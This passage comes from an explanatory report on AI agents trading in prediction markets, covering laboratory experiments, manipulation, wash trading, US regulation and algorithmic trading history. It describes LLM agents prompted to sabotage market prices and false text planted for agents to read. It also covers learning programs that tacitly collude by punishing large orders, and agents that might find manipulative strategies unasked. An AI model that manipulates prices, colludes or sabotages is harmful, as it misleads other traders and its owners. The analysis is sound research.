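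Lopez-Lira suggests that AI agents may be better at correcting prices that are too low than prices that are too high. But two of the eight agents were told to be optimistic, and none were told to be pessimistic. The others were two market makers, two speculators and two investors with no special outlook. Agents also could not sell shares they did not own, although each began with 10,000. Repeating the test with two pessimists in place of the optimists would show whether the models or the instructions kept the price high.

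### People and AI agents in one market

Real exchanges combine people, older trading programs and AI agents, so laboratory markets that mix people and AI agents would be a better guide to them than markets of AI agents alone. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes one such design, in which people and artificial agents bet on whether published scientific findings would replicate.

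The human participants, recruited in early 2023, received the papers two days in advance. They then traded with an LMSR alongside agents from a market the researchers had already trained. Everyone could trade only one share at a time, and the system processed the agents' orders first. Participants traded in five markets and kept their final cash from one. They learned which one only after trading ended, which gave them a reason to take all five seriously.

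Researchers could use this design to test whether agents add information that people lack, by running the same questions with people alone and with agents alone. To learn much about today's exchanges, they would need to use current AI agents. The one-share limit removes errors in bet size and stops one confident agent from moving the price far in a single order.

People may also trade differently when they know that AI agents are present. *Human Trust of AI Agents* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a study of a game in which players try to guess a fraction of the average guess. If everyone reasons perfectly, they all choose zero. People chose zero more often when their opponents were language models, and said this was because they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate.

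The same expectation could harm a prediction market. If people assume that an AI agent's order reflects good reasoning, they may follow a mistaken trade when they should bet against it. On an exchange that does not identify AI agents, people would have to guess which orders came from one, so the effect might be weaker, or they might trust orders that did not come from an AI agent.

### What the laboratories leave out

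The agents in these experiments are given facts or dividend rules that are true and relevant, whereas an agent on Polymarket has to find evidence and decide whether to believe it. In Galanis's markets, the three facts were also independent of each other and together settled the question. Agents in real markets may all read the same news article, and even their combined evidence usually leaves the outcome uncertain. The experiments therefore exclude some of the shared errors that could do the most damage to real prices.

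Inference was also easier for these agents because they knew exactly who had been told what. On an exchange, a sudden purchase could come from an insider, an arbitrageur, a sports fan or a confused agent, and other traders have to judge how much information it contains.

The AI agents did not trade for real money either. A model may respond to a balance in its prompt much as it would to a real account, but the experiments had no owners who could switch off agents after losses or give more money to successful ones. Unlike Begin and colleagues, Galanis also gave every agent fresh money for each market, so weak traders never lost their influence. Longer experiments could reveal behaviour that short ones miss, such as collusion, which simulated traders have learned in other studies.

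Finally, the agents had no other market to copy from, and nobody else could join. An agent on Kalshi can look up the same contract on Polymarket, which may give it a good price without any reasoning about other traders. An open exchange also lets specialists look for wrong prices. If the price were stuck at 0.50 in the dirty faces market, a fourth trader who knew the contract was worthless could earn up to £69 by correcting it. In the laboratory, the price stays wrong unless one of the original three agents works out the answer.

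## Manipulating a market in which AI agents trade

The trading mistakes described so far were accidents, but a manipulator deliberately moves a price away from what the evidence supports, often at a loss. Economists have long argued that such attempts usually fail and can even make prices more accurate, because they offer easy profits to better-informed traders. Experiments with people support this when manipulators have modest resources, but not when a manipulator controls much of the money or when the distortion is too small to be worth correcting. AI agents could correct distortions more cheaply than people can, but a manipulator may also be able to mislead the agents without losing money in the market.

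### How a manipulator can improve a price

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, add a manipulator to a version of Kyle's model, in which market makers set the price after seeing the total of all orders. The manipulator wants to make money but also wants the price p to be close to a target t, so its goal has the form

trading profit − k × (p − t)²

where k is how much it cares about the price. Everyone else knows k but is uncertain about t.

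The market makers subtract the orders they expect from the manipulator, so the manipulator's average target doesn't affect the price. If everyone expects a campaign to buy 1,000 contracts on its own candidate, and it does, the price stays the same. Only the unexpected part of the manipulator's orders moves the price, in the same way that noise traders' orders do.

More noise makes information more profitable, and in the earlier example of Kyle's model the added noise made research worth its cost. When a manipulator supplies the noise, its losses help pay for the research.

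In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects real-money markets to become more accurate on average as more wealthy interests are known to want to manipulate them. The price in any one market can still be wrong. In a discussion on the blog, a reader asked how to distinguish an insider from a manipulator who imitates one. In a model like Kyle's, the market makers can't, because they see only the total of the orders and move the price by the amount that such a total usually justifies.

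In a passage quoted in the same discussion, Hanson and Oprea list their model's assumptions. They assume that traders don't mind risk, have unlimited money, pay no trading costs and have no information about what other traders know. They also assume that there is one rational manipulator, that everyone knows how much it cares about the price, and that the contract's value and the errors in traders' information follow normal distributions. Hanson and Oprea accept that readers can reasonably question how well such a model describes real markets. One critic in the discussion objected that an unlimited budget is a best case, and that a useful model would start from typical budgets.

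How far a manipulator can move the price depends heavily on its budget. If Kelly traders all estimate that an event has a 30% chance, and a manipulator with a third of the money bets as though the event were certain, the wealth-weighted price is 53 cents. The other traders do not push it back down to 30 cents because they are already betting as much against the event as the Kelly formula allows.

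### Laboratory markets with manipulators

The first experiments suggested that markets can withstand manipulation. In a 2006 study, Hanson, Oprea and Porter paid some traders a bonus that rose with the median trading price. The other traders knew that these manipulators wanted to push the price up and allowed for it, so the manipulation had no effect.

Oprea, Porter and colleagues, in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, made the test harder by adding observers who forecast the outcome from the market price alone. Manipulators earned a bonus for each observer whose forecast matched a target unrelated to the true outcome. The manipulators tried to move prices, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate than in markets without manipulators.

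*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes an experiment designed to favor the manipulator. Eight traders bet on whether an asset was worth 100 or 0, and each had a private clue that was right two times in three. In 16 of the 20 rounds, a manipulator who knew the asset's value and held a third of all the money also took part. The manipulator was paid only according to how much observers invested in the wrong outcome, so trading losses didn't matter. The other traders knew that a manipulator might be present but not when.

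Deck and colleagues compared the average price in each round with the price implied by all eight clues together. Without manipulators, the correlation between the two was 0.69, or 0.59 when traders had more cash. In the session with manipulators, it was 0.02, and average prices stayed between 46 and 72 although the clues implied prices from about 1 to 99. The manipulators mainly affected completed trades, so the open offers to buy and sell still carried information.

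The manipulators in this experiment knew the truth and tried to hide it, as a company might try to conceal a coming product delay. Hanson and Oprea's model instead treats manipulators as noise traders, whose trades are unrelated to the truth. That model better fits a campaign that wants its candidate to look popular, and so wants a high price whatever the candidate's chances are. The experiment's result comes from a single session with one group of eight traders, so another group might have resisted manipulation better.

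A trader can have a similar effect without intending to mislead anyone. Deck and colleagues describe an experiment by Veiga and Vorsatz in which a simple program bought early and sold late, whatever the price. It raised the average price when the asset was worth little and some people knew its exact value, but it did not significantly change the final price. The program made money, and both the informed and uninformed people lost money.

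Manipulation can also do harm by making people distrust accurate prices. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) had participants act as managers who could base a decision on a market price. Managers relied too little on the price when manipulators were present, and suspicion of manipulation led to worse decisions even when there was none. A 2019 version of the study reports that manipulators made prices less informative, but that decision-makers could still have gained by following them.

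### Attempts in real markets

People have often tried to manipulate political betting markets. Rhode and Strumpf, in a review quoted by Deck and colleagues, found that prices almost always moved at first and then quickly returned to near their earlier level. Other researchers manipulated a market on the 1999 Berlin state election, but the effect did not last. In an experiment at a racetrack, the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on random horses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. Their effect on the odds seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes.

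Historical cases are hard to judge because nobody knows what the price would have been without the suspicious trades. Rothschild and Sethi studied a large trader on the exchange Intrade whose bets on the 2012 US presidential election looked like an attempt to manipulate the market. Large bets on one candidate could come from a manipulator, a confident supporter, or someone hedging a business that would suffer if that candidate won.

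Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, avoided this problem by moving prices at random. They chose 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet with a currency that they could donate to charity but not withdraw. In each market, they bought Yes until the price rose five points, bought No until it fell five points, or did nothing. These trades initially raised prices in the Yes group by about ten points relative to the No group.

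| Time after the trade | Remaining gap | Share of the gap that had closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Markets with more traders recovered faster. After a week, the gap had closed by 33% in markets with an above-median number and by 17% in the rest. It had closed by 47% in markets whose question was also on Metaculus, compared with 23% in the others. The Metaculus difference is only weakly significant, but it makes sense, because traders with an outside forecast have less reason to trust a distorted price.

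These markets were very small, because Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have cost more than about $2 to move by five points. At a price near 50 cents, $2 buys fewer than four contracts that pay a dollar each, so a trader who reversed the move could expect to gain about ten cents. The researchers later repeated the experiment with four-point moves in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, and again found that prices partly recovered but some of the effect lasted. Those trades cost about $16 on average, so a trader who reversed one could still expect to gain less than a dollar.

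Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment is good evidence that small distortions survive in small markets. It is much weaker evidence about large markets, where a manipulator would have to spend far more and other traders could earn far more by responding. They also suggest that their trades worked partly because a five-point move looks plausible. A jump of 30 points would probably attract more suspicion.

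### What changes when the traders are AI agents

A distorted price lasts longer if traders treat it as evidence. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market of 11 cautious traders in which an outsider pushed the price from 50 to 55 cents. The traders reversed about 40% of the push when they kept their own beliefs, but none of it when they fully adopted the market price as their belief.

AI agents may be especially exposed to manipulation, because giving weight to the market price is usually good practice but makes them less likely to correct a manipulated price. Suppose an agent's own forecast is 50% and it gives the price two thirds of the weight, as the best mix in *AIA Forecaster* did. If a manipulator pushed the price from 50 to 55 cents, the agent would think the contract was overpriced by only 1.7 cents. The spread and fees could easily make that too small to trade on.

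Galanis tested a mild form of this by starting laboratory markets at 0.30, 0.50 or 0.70. The starting price made no detectable difference on average, but it mattered in the hardest version, where agents struggled to work out the answer themselves. This fits the idea that agents rely on the price most when they have little other information. Manipulation on an exchange differs somewhat from setting a starting price, because an agent would see a purchase that might have come from someone with better information.

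Agents could also make manipulation harder by supplying the kind of outside forecast that seems to have helped the Manifold markets. An agent can do this for almost any question if it forecasts from news and data before it looks at the market price. Its developer could have it investigate large gaps between its forecast and the price instead of averaging the two.

Hanson and Oprea also assume that traders know nothing about one another's information. This is less true when many traders use the same public model, because anyone can run the model to get a good idea of what those traders believe. A manipulator could look for questions on which the model's forecast is easy to push in one direction. An honest trader could use the same method to find the model's mistakes and bet against them. But the manipulator has the advantage of choosing the market, while honest traders would have to watch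 all of them.

Planted information is a bigger problem for the theory. In the model, manipulators can only place orders, and their losses attract informed traders. Someone who puts false text where agents are likely to read it doesn't have to lose money. They could buy contracts first, wait for the agents to push up the price, and sell to them. The false text also affects the traders who are supposed to correct the price, as the misleading comments did in Ross and colleagues' simulation.

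Human traders also fall for false reports, and they may check a surprising claim no more carefully than an agent would. But agents that share a model and a search tool may all accept the same false report within minutes. Agents would be harder to mislead all at once if they used different sources or looked for a second source before trading.

The best reason for optimism is that agents can correct small errors cheaply and at any hour, but automation alone does not guarantee that they will. Programs already did much of the trading on Manifold when Rasooly and Rozzi ran their main experiment in 2023 and 2024, and the distortions still lasted for months. A program that only compares prices would miss a plausible five-point error. Detecting one requires a forecast that is accurate to within a few points.

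### Markets with hostile agents

Begin and colleagues tested what happens when some agents try to make the price wrong. They used the same ten-agent Llama markets and the same kind of questions as in their work on shared errors. They prompted the hostile agents to work out the truth and bet against it. For comparison, they had similar groups debate each question. Each agent gave an answer with reasons, read the others' responses, and answered again.

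| Honest agents | Hostile agents | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better when most agents were honest, and the market did better when most were hostile. Several of these figures have wide margins of error, such as 11 points for the debate with eight hostile agents, but with nine, the market's advantage is larger than chance would easily explain. The results can't be used to measure how much harm a single hostile agent does, because the paper gives the same 67.6% for a market with no hostile agents.

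The market with nine hostile agents was surprisingly accurate. A single honest agent gets about 70% of these questions right. If the hostile agents had reliably found the same answers as an honest agent, bet against those answers and controlled the price, the market would have been right only about 30% of the time.

One possible reason is that agents kept their gains and losses from one question to the next, so hostile agents that lost money had less to spend on later attacks, a limit that doesn't exist in a debate. The small model may also have been bad at following the hostile instruction. Accuracy stayed well above 30% even in the debate, where no money was involved, which suggests this. A more capable model would probably sabotage more effectively.

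Begin and colleagues then added a rule that stopped hostile agents from trading when the price of the right answer was already above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.65, the hostile agents skipped about 45% of their trades. Accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2% with eight hostile agents, and from 58.4% to 75.2% with nine. The researchers call this behavior self-deterrence, and argue that overturning a market that already strongly favors one answer would be prohibitively expensive.

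The word "self-deterrence" is misleading, because the program around the model cancelled the bets. The model itself received the same hostile prompt as before and did not decide to hold back. Each agent started with $100, so it could also afford to push the wrong answer to 50 cents. In a market with b = 100, moving the price there from 10 cents costs 100 × log(0.9 / 0.5), or about $59, and the cost never exceeds $69.31, however low the price starts. A hostile agent would expect to lose that money, but a manipulator may be willing to accept the loss.

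The rule also required the program to know which answer was right, which a real manipulator might not know. The program stopped hostile trades when the market favoured the right answer and allowed them when it favoured the wrong one. Some of the allowed trades would have helped the market, because when the model believed a common misconception, a hostile agent that bet against its own belief was betting on the truth. This may be why a market with eight hostile agents scored higher than markets with none, which scored 68% to 70%, although the margin of error is seven points.

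Begin and colleagues describe the improvement as an upper bound because their honest agents were overconfident. These agents made large bets, which quickly pushed the price of a right answer past the threshold at which the hostile agents stopped trading. Honest agents with more realistic confidence would bet less, so the price would stay below the threshold for longer and the hostile agents would place more bets. They add that an adversary with a better strategy than a fixed rule might partly overcome the effect.

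### Fake volume

Wash trading means trading with oneself to make a market look busier than it is. It costs little more than the fees, because the trader owns both sides. Someone might do it to earn rewards that depend on volume, or to make a price look more trustworthy.

Dubach found that wallets trading with themselves accounted for a median of 1% of a market's volume on Polymarket, with a maximum of 22%. These figures are minimums, because the method misses anyone who trades between two wallets of their own. Studies that looked for suspicious patterns across accounts on unregulated cryptocurrency exchanges estimated that self-trading made up 25% to 70% of volume. Dubach warns against a direct comparison, because those exchanges offer stronger rewards for fake volume, such as higher places in public rankings. The true share of self-trading on Polymarket is probably above 1% in the typical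 market, but these data do not show by how much.

Because Polymarket displays the last trade price when the spread is wide, a wash trade can change the displayed price without changing what other traders are willing to pay. If the bid is 30 cents and the ask is 50 cents, for example, a wash trade could set the displayed price at 31% or 49%. An agent that reads the order book would see that neither figure is very informative.

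Wash trading could also make agents trust a manipulated price too much. The Manifold experiment showed that markets with more real activity were harder to manipulate, so a sensible agent might give more weight to prices in busy markets, and fake volume makes a market look busy. Agents may also misread which side is buying. Dubach found that the direction of trades inferred from Polymarket's public order-book feed matched the blockchain record only about 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. An agent that wants to follow or resist a wave of buying should use the blockchain record, which also shows the wallets on each side.

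### What the law prohibits and who is responsible

US law already covers most of this conduct. The Commodity Exchange Act, which governs these exchanges, prohibits price manipulation, wash trading and spoofing (placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone accepts). A 2011 Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) rule also prohibits fraud in connection with these contracts, including intentional or reckless false statements. Planting a false report to profit from a bet can therefore be illegal even if the bet looks ordinary.

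Exchanges registered with the CFTC, such as Kalshi, must ban wash trading, fraud and manipulation in their own rules and avoid listing contracts that are easy to manipulate. According to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*, the commission has warned that bets on whether someone will say a certain word, meet someone or attend an event carry a heightened risk, and that platforms must address this risk before listing such contracts. A speaker can manipulate a bet on their words by changing the outcome instead of the price, so the price may turn out to be accurate only because someone arranged the outcome.

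On 23 November 2026, the CFTC replaced nine years of temporary arrangements for prediction markets with permanent reporting rules and a requirement to identify traders, as Gayed (2026) reports in *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File*. On 3 December, it proposed strict rules on advertising to the public, and the next day it approved a two-step public-interest test for contracts in place of blanket bans, according to Gayed (2026) in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*.

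Identifying traders should make it easier to catch one person who trades between several accounts, but it would not show whether a person, a simple program or a language model chose the trades. To learn how much of a market depended on one model, regulators would need exchanges to collect that information separately. Begin and colleagues suggest that platforms monitor the effective number of forecasters and consider having traders disclose which models they use.

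In April 2026, the CFTC also took action against the soldier accused of insider trading over Polymarket bets on Nicolás Maduro's removal (Nechepurenko, 2026, *Information Leakage at Population Scale*). Insider trading, unlike manipulation, tends to move a price towards the truth, and the accused in this case could be identified. A manipulator who spreads false information through anonymous accounts and trades from several wallets would be harder to trace.

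Automated trading is legal on US exchanges. Principles the CFTC adopted in 2020 require exchanges to have rules and controls to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, but leave much of the detail to each exchange. The principles are better suited to stopping a faulty program that floods the market with orders than an agent that places a few orders a day for bad reasons.

An AI agent cannot pay a fine, so the people and companies behind it are responsible for what it does. In a 2024 advisory, CFTC staff reminded regulated firms that their existing obligations still apply when they use AI. An owner who tells an agent to push up a price is in much the same legal position as one who places the orders by hand.

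The law is less clear when an owner asks only for profit and the agent finds a manipulative way to make it. Liability for price manipulation and spoofing depends on intent, and it is hard to say whose intent counts if the owner did not know about the strategy. The 2011 fraud rule also covers recklessness, so a regulator might argue that leaving the agent unsupervised was reckless. Two agents with the same owner could also trade with each other by accident, for example because they read different news. The trading records would then look like wash trading, even though nobody meant to fake volume.

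The available evidence would depend on the type of agent. A customer of Public approves fixed rules before the program trades, which leaves a record of what the customer wanted. An agent that makes a new decision before each order leaves only its instructions and whatever its developer chose to log. A log of the agent's forecasts would help an honest owner show that its bets followed from them. But if the agent often bets against its own forecasts, as the GPT models did in Pal and colleagues' experiment, the log would show trades such as buying Yes at 60 cents after forecasting a 40% chance, and a manipulator's records might look the same.

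## What automated trading in other financial markets shows

Automated trading spread through stock markets long before it reached Polymarket. It made large stocks cheaper to trade and helped prices reflect news within seconds. But it also seems to have reduced the reward for uncovering information before it becomes public, and that reward matters more in a market meant to forecast. In simulations, trading programs that learn by trial and error often settle on strategies that make prices less accurate, although nobody designed them to.

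### Cheaper trading and quicker prices

It is hard to tell whether automated trading improves a market, because programs may trade more in markets that already work well. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld got around this problem in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011) by studying a change at the New York Stock Exchange. Dealers called specialists used to publish each stock's best bid and ask by hand. In early 2003, the exchange began switching stocks in stages to a system that updated these quotes automatically whenever the order book changed. Faster quotes benefit trading programs most, so the researchers could treat the switch as an outside cause of increased algorithmic trading.

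Spreads narrowed after the switch, especially for large stocks, and market makers lost less to better-informed traders. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (2011), quotes also became more informative, while trades revealed less. This was probably because programs changed their offers as soon as news arrived, so prices could adjust before anyone traded. Narrower spreads should help prediction markets too, because they let traders profit from correcting smaller errors. But most event contracts have few traders and are more like small stocks, for which the benefit was less clear.

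Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014), in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, studied firms whose programs trade very quickly and usually hold positions briefly. They separated lasting price changes from temporary errors that soon reversed. High-frequency traders bought and sold in the direction of the lasting changes and against the errors, even on the most volatile days. They did this by accepting other traders' offers, while their own standing offers tended to fill just before the price moved against them. Algorithms set the price in about 42% of the trades in the 2014 study's sample, according to Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*.

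The direction of these firms' trades predicted price changes only a few seconds ahead. Such short-term information is useful in a contract on the next 15 minutes of bitcoin trading, but it adds almost nothing to the forecast of an election three months away.

### Less research before an announcement

In *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, Weller (2018) measured how much of the news in company announcements was reflected in share prices beforehand. Suppose a share rises by 10% between a month before an earnings report and a few days after it. If most of the rise comes before the report, investors have already worked out much of the news.

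Across 54,879 stock-quarters (one stock in one quarter), prices contained 9% to 13% less information before an announcement for each standard deviation increase in algorithmic trading. The effect appeared up to a month before the announcement.

One explanation is that trading programs take some of the profit from research. An investor who has studied a company usually buys gradually, to avoid pushing up the price. If a program detects the pattern and buys first, the investor pays more for the remaining shares. Research then earns less, and some investors stop doing it.

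A randomised experiment by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supports this account. The SEC gave some stocks a larger tick size, the smallest step by which a price can change. Algorithmic trading in those stocks fell, and their prices before earnings announcements became better predictors of the earnings. A larger tick also changes trading costs, so the drop in algorithmic trading may not explain the whole improvement.

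Weller's result is compatible with the findings of Brogaard and colleagues, because trading programs can speed up the response to public news while discouraging people from looking for news that is not yet public. A prediction market needs the news that is not yet public more, since its price is useful only before the outcome is known.

The problem could be worse on Polymarket, because a program can follow a skilled wallet's public trades without having to detect a hidden pattern. Losing skilled traders would make forecasts less accurate. Galanis cites a study of prediction markets in which informed traders were a small minority and markets with informed traders forecast better than those without them.

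Unlike most of the older programs, AI agents can do research themselves. An agent that reads court filings before a ruling may supply the kind of information that declined in Weller's data. Galanis also cites evidence that hedge funds using generative AI earn risk-adjusted annual returns two to four percentage points higher than funds that don't. This suggests that AI helps traders find profitable information, though some of the gain could come from reacting faster to public news.

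### The race for speed

A fast program can profit without forecasting anything. Suppose a futures contract and a fund follow the same share index. Their prices move together from minute to minute, but one may move a few milliseconds before the other. The fastest trader can then accept an outdated offer in the slower market.

Cramton, Budish and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), used exchange data with millisecond timestamps to show that opportunities to profit from out-of-date offers are a normal feature of markets that process orders one at a time. The slides *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate* point out that firms spend money to become faster than one another, but the profits remain and go to whoever is fastest at the time. Market makers lose money on their out-of-date offers and have to widen their spreads to cover the losses.

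Cramton and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions as a remedy. The exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and execute them together at one price. A trader who arrived a millisecond earlier would gain nothing, so traders would have to compete on price.

The same kind of race occurred on Polymarket, where a wallet bought 15-minute cryptocurrency contracts when the odds lagged behind prices on other exchanges. An AI agent that needs half a minute to read an article will usually lose such a race. If the agent has a standing bid of 60 cents for Yes and news cuts the contract's value to 40 cents, a faster program can sell to it at 60. The agent loses 20 cents a contract, even though its forecast was reasonable when it placed the bid. Auctions every tenth of a second would do little to help an agent this slow. It would need to cancel its bids before scheduled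 news or accept worse prices to trade immediately.

### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered the same day. During the crash, an automated program was rapidly selling a large number of E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines every E-mini transaction from that day and the three days before.

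High-frequency traders normally bought and sold quickly while keeping their positions small, and they continued to do so as prices fell. They soon sold the contracts they bought, often to one another, so trading was heavy even though few traders wanted to hold the contracts. In an earlier version of their paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse.

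A prediction market has some protection against this, because traders can buy underpriced contracts and hold them until settlement. But this requires a trader with both a forecast and spare money at the right moment, and a small market may have no such trader for hours. Someone who saw high volume during the fall could also mistake programs trading contracts with each other for agreement about the new price.

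On 1 August 2012, a software error at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, caused its system to send millions of orders to the market while handling 212 small customer orders, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. In 45 minutes, the system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that Knight lost more than $460 million and came close to bankruptcy.

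The cause was a failed software update. The SEC found that Knight's computers had sent emails identifying an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight also had no adequate check that compared the orders leaving its system with those entering it, and its financial controls could not stop orders that took the firm past its capital limits.

An AI agent needs the same kind of check, written in ordinary code that can block any order outside the owner's limits. A single agent on Polymarket can do less damage than Knight's system did, because it can lose only what is in its account. A faulty update to a popular agent would be harder to contain, because it could cause thousands of accounts to place small mistaken orders without any account exceeding its own limit.

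### How trading programs learn to hold back

The programs at Knight followed fixed rules. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates programs that learn how much to trade. The simulation uses a version of Kyle's model with a new asset in every period and several informed traders, who all know the asset's value, v. The market also has noise traders, a market maker, and investors who ignore news and buy whenever the price is below its usual level.

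Informed traders earn more as a group if each one holds back, because smaller orders move the price less. But any one of them can gain by ordering more while the others hold back. If n traders compete and each contract moves the price by λ from its starting level p₀, each trader's best order is

x = (v − p₀) / ((n + 1)λ)

If they act as a cartel to maximise their joint profit, each orders only

x = (v − p₀) / (2nλ)

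With the same price impact, two competing traders on average move the price two thirds of the way to the level their information supports, while two traders in a cartel move it halfway. If the price starts at 50 cents and the information supports 60, it reaches an average of 56.7 cents with competition and 55 cents with a cartel.

Dou and colleagues' programs knew none of this. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps an estimate of how valuable each order size is in each situation. After every trade, it updates one estimate:

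new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

The researchers set α, the weight on the latest result, to 0.01 and ρ, the weight on future profits, to 0.95. A situation consisted of the current asset's value and the previous asset's value and price. The programs tried random order sizes at first and gradually did so less often. They could not communicate, yet they ended up earning more than traders competing with each other would.

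When there was little noise and many investors ignored news, the programs learned to punish large orders:

1. At first, most orders were random. Large orders earned more than small ones against random opponents, so the programs gave them high estimates.
2. As random orders became rarer, all the programs began placing large orders. Prices moved strongly, profits fell, and the estimates for large orders slowly declined.
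3. Small orders eventually had the higher estimate in situations where the previous price had moved only moderately. When every program placed small orders, the next price also moved moderately, so the pattern continued.
4. After a strong price move, large orders still had the higher estimate. All the programs therefore switched to large orders for a while and earned less.

The fourth step deters cheating, because a program that places a large order moves the price and sets off a period of low profits. The researchers tested this by disturbing the price with an unexpected noise trade. A trade equal to about 0.25% of a program's usual order did not change what the programs did next. A trade of about 2.5% or more made both programs trade aggressively in the following period, and less aggressively in the one after. When the researchers hid past prices from the programs, the extra profits disappeared.

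Two programs trading this way captured about 75% of the additional profit that a cartel would earn, which put their profits about 10% above the competitive level. The error in the price grows by a larger percentage. In the example that starts at 50 cents, a 75% share of the cartel's gain corresponds to a price of about 55.8 cents, which raises the remaining error by about a quarter, from 3.3 cents to 4.2.

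When there was a lot of noise, the programs held back for a different reason, which involved no punishment:

1. A program placed a large order, and noise traders happened to trade in the same direction. The price moved sharply and the program lost money.
2. The program cut its estimate for large orders and stopped placing them, so it never discovered that the loss had been bad luck.
3. If noise traders instead happened to trade in the opposite direction, the program made a large profit and overestimated the value of large orders. It kept placing them, and later results corrected the estimate.
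4. Bad luck therefore had a lasting effect and good luck did not. Large orders depend most on luck, so the programs gave them up, and each program gained from the others' caution.

Dou and colleagues tested this by forcing one program to place a larger order in a single period. That program earned more and the other lost money, but neither changed its behaviour afterwards. The same bias appeared at any level of noise when few investors ignored news. In that case, market makers focused on setting an accurate price, and informed traders had to trade cautiously to keep their advantage. Past prices contained too little information to reveal who had placed a large order.

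The researchers call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both made prices less informative, though they generally weakened as the number of informed programs rose from two to nine. A regulator could not easily prevent both with one rule. For example, limiting a program's memory might stop it from punishing large orders, but could also make it more likely to give up good strategies after bad luck.

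Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling any of this collusion, because the word implies a secret agreement and the Wharton paper says there was none. The objection is reasonable, especially for programs that merely learned the wrong lesson from bad luck, but it doesn't address the effect on prices. The single informed trader in Kyle's original model also limits its trading to protect its profit, which makes the price less accurate.

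### Market makers that do not learn to compete

Colliard and colleagues had similar learning programs set prices. Two market makers quote a price to one client at a time for an asset equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. Clients know something about its value and are more likely to buy when it is worth 4, so the competitive price is 2.68, above the average value of 2.

After a million clients, the programs charged an average of 4.97. The price was above the competitive level in all 1,000 runs. The programs could not base their prices on what had happened earlier, so they could not punish each other for charging less.

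The programs failed to compete because they learned very little from each sale. When both programs charge 5, each earns an average of 0.30 per client. A program that cut its price to 4.90 would win every sale and earn an average of 0.59. But on any one attempt, the client might not buy, or the asset might turn out to be worth 4, and the price cut would look like a mistake. The gain from undercutting also shrinks as prices fall, and the programs experiment less over time, so they stop trying lower prices before they reach the competitive price.

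When the asset was more volatile, the programs risked larger losses to informed clients. After training, they raised prices when volatility increased but did not lower them when it fell. Adding market makers brought prices closer to the competitive level. A smaller tick size sometimes made prices worse, because the programs had more prices to try and learned less about each one.

A markup this large is unlikely in prediction markets. The average price of 4.97 was higher than the asset could ever be worth, and clients paid it only because the simulation gave many of them strong personal reasons to buy. Few people would pay more than a dollar for a contract that pays at most a dollar. A smaller markup could still let small pricing errors persist, because wider spreads would make them unprofitable to correct.

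### How far the evidence applies to event contracts

A fixed end date does not prevent the behaviour that Dou and colleagues describe, because every asset in their simulations also pays off at the end of its period. The type of payoff matters more. The simulations reveal each asset's exact value, which the trading programs can compare with the price, whereas an event contract's outcome doesn't show whether the right price was 56 cents or 60. Traders with different forecasts would therefore struggle to tell whether someone had placed too large an order.

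Agents that share a model and trade on a transparent exchange could meet the conditions for punishment better than most human traders. Copies of the same model often make nearly the same forecasts. Polymarket's public records also show each wallet's trades, so an agent would not have to infer them from the price.

They would still have to learn it, and the simulated programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle into stable strategies. A program that traded one 15-minute contract after another would need about 570 years to reach 20 million periods. Such learning is practical only in a simulator, where, according to Dou and colleagues, hedge funds often train programs of this kind.

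Language models could arrive at smaller orders more directly, because their training data covers price impact and they can reason that smaller orders are cheaper. Holding back for that reason is ordinary good trading, as in Kyle's model. Maintaining a punishment scheme requires planning over many rounds, and the agents in Galanis's experiments showed little sign that they could do this. An agent that keeps notes on its past trades seems more likely to make the other error, abandoning a sound strategy after an unlucky loss. Its developer could reduce this risk by judging strategies over many contracts and comparing forecasts with outcomes, instead of letting the agent react to its latest profit or loss.

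The number of competitors may matter more than the type of program. Large stocks attract many firms that compete to correct prices and offer narrow spreads. A contract on a local election may have only one or two informed traders and a single market maker, and the simulated programs did the most harm under those conditions. Cheap AI agents could improve such a market by adding competitors, as long as they don't all run on the same model.

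## AI forecasting systems that read market prices and trade on them

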